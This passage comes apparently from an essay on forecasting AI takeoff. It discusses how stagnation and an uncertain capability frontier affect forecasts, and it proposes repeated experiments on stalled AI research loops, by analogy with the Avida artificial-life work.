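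In principle, stagnation matters most for the height of a takeoff, but this is also where artificial life gives the least guidance. Its record makes it more likely that any period of acceleration will end, but doesn't show where the frontier for AI lies, which could be far above human level. Because x is a logarithm, mistakes about the frontier can greatly change the forecast. If x = 1 stood for research that is 10,000 times cheaper than today, x = 0.5 would still mean 100 times cheaper.

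Longer experiments on AI loops could narrow this down. Researchers could run a loop with a fixed model and budget until it seems to stall, then restart it several times from the same point, as Wiser and colleagues did with Avida. Cost would be an obstacle, as it was in the ignition test Srikanth and colleagues ran on AIDE².
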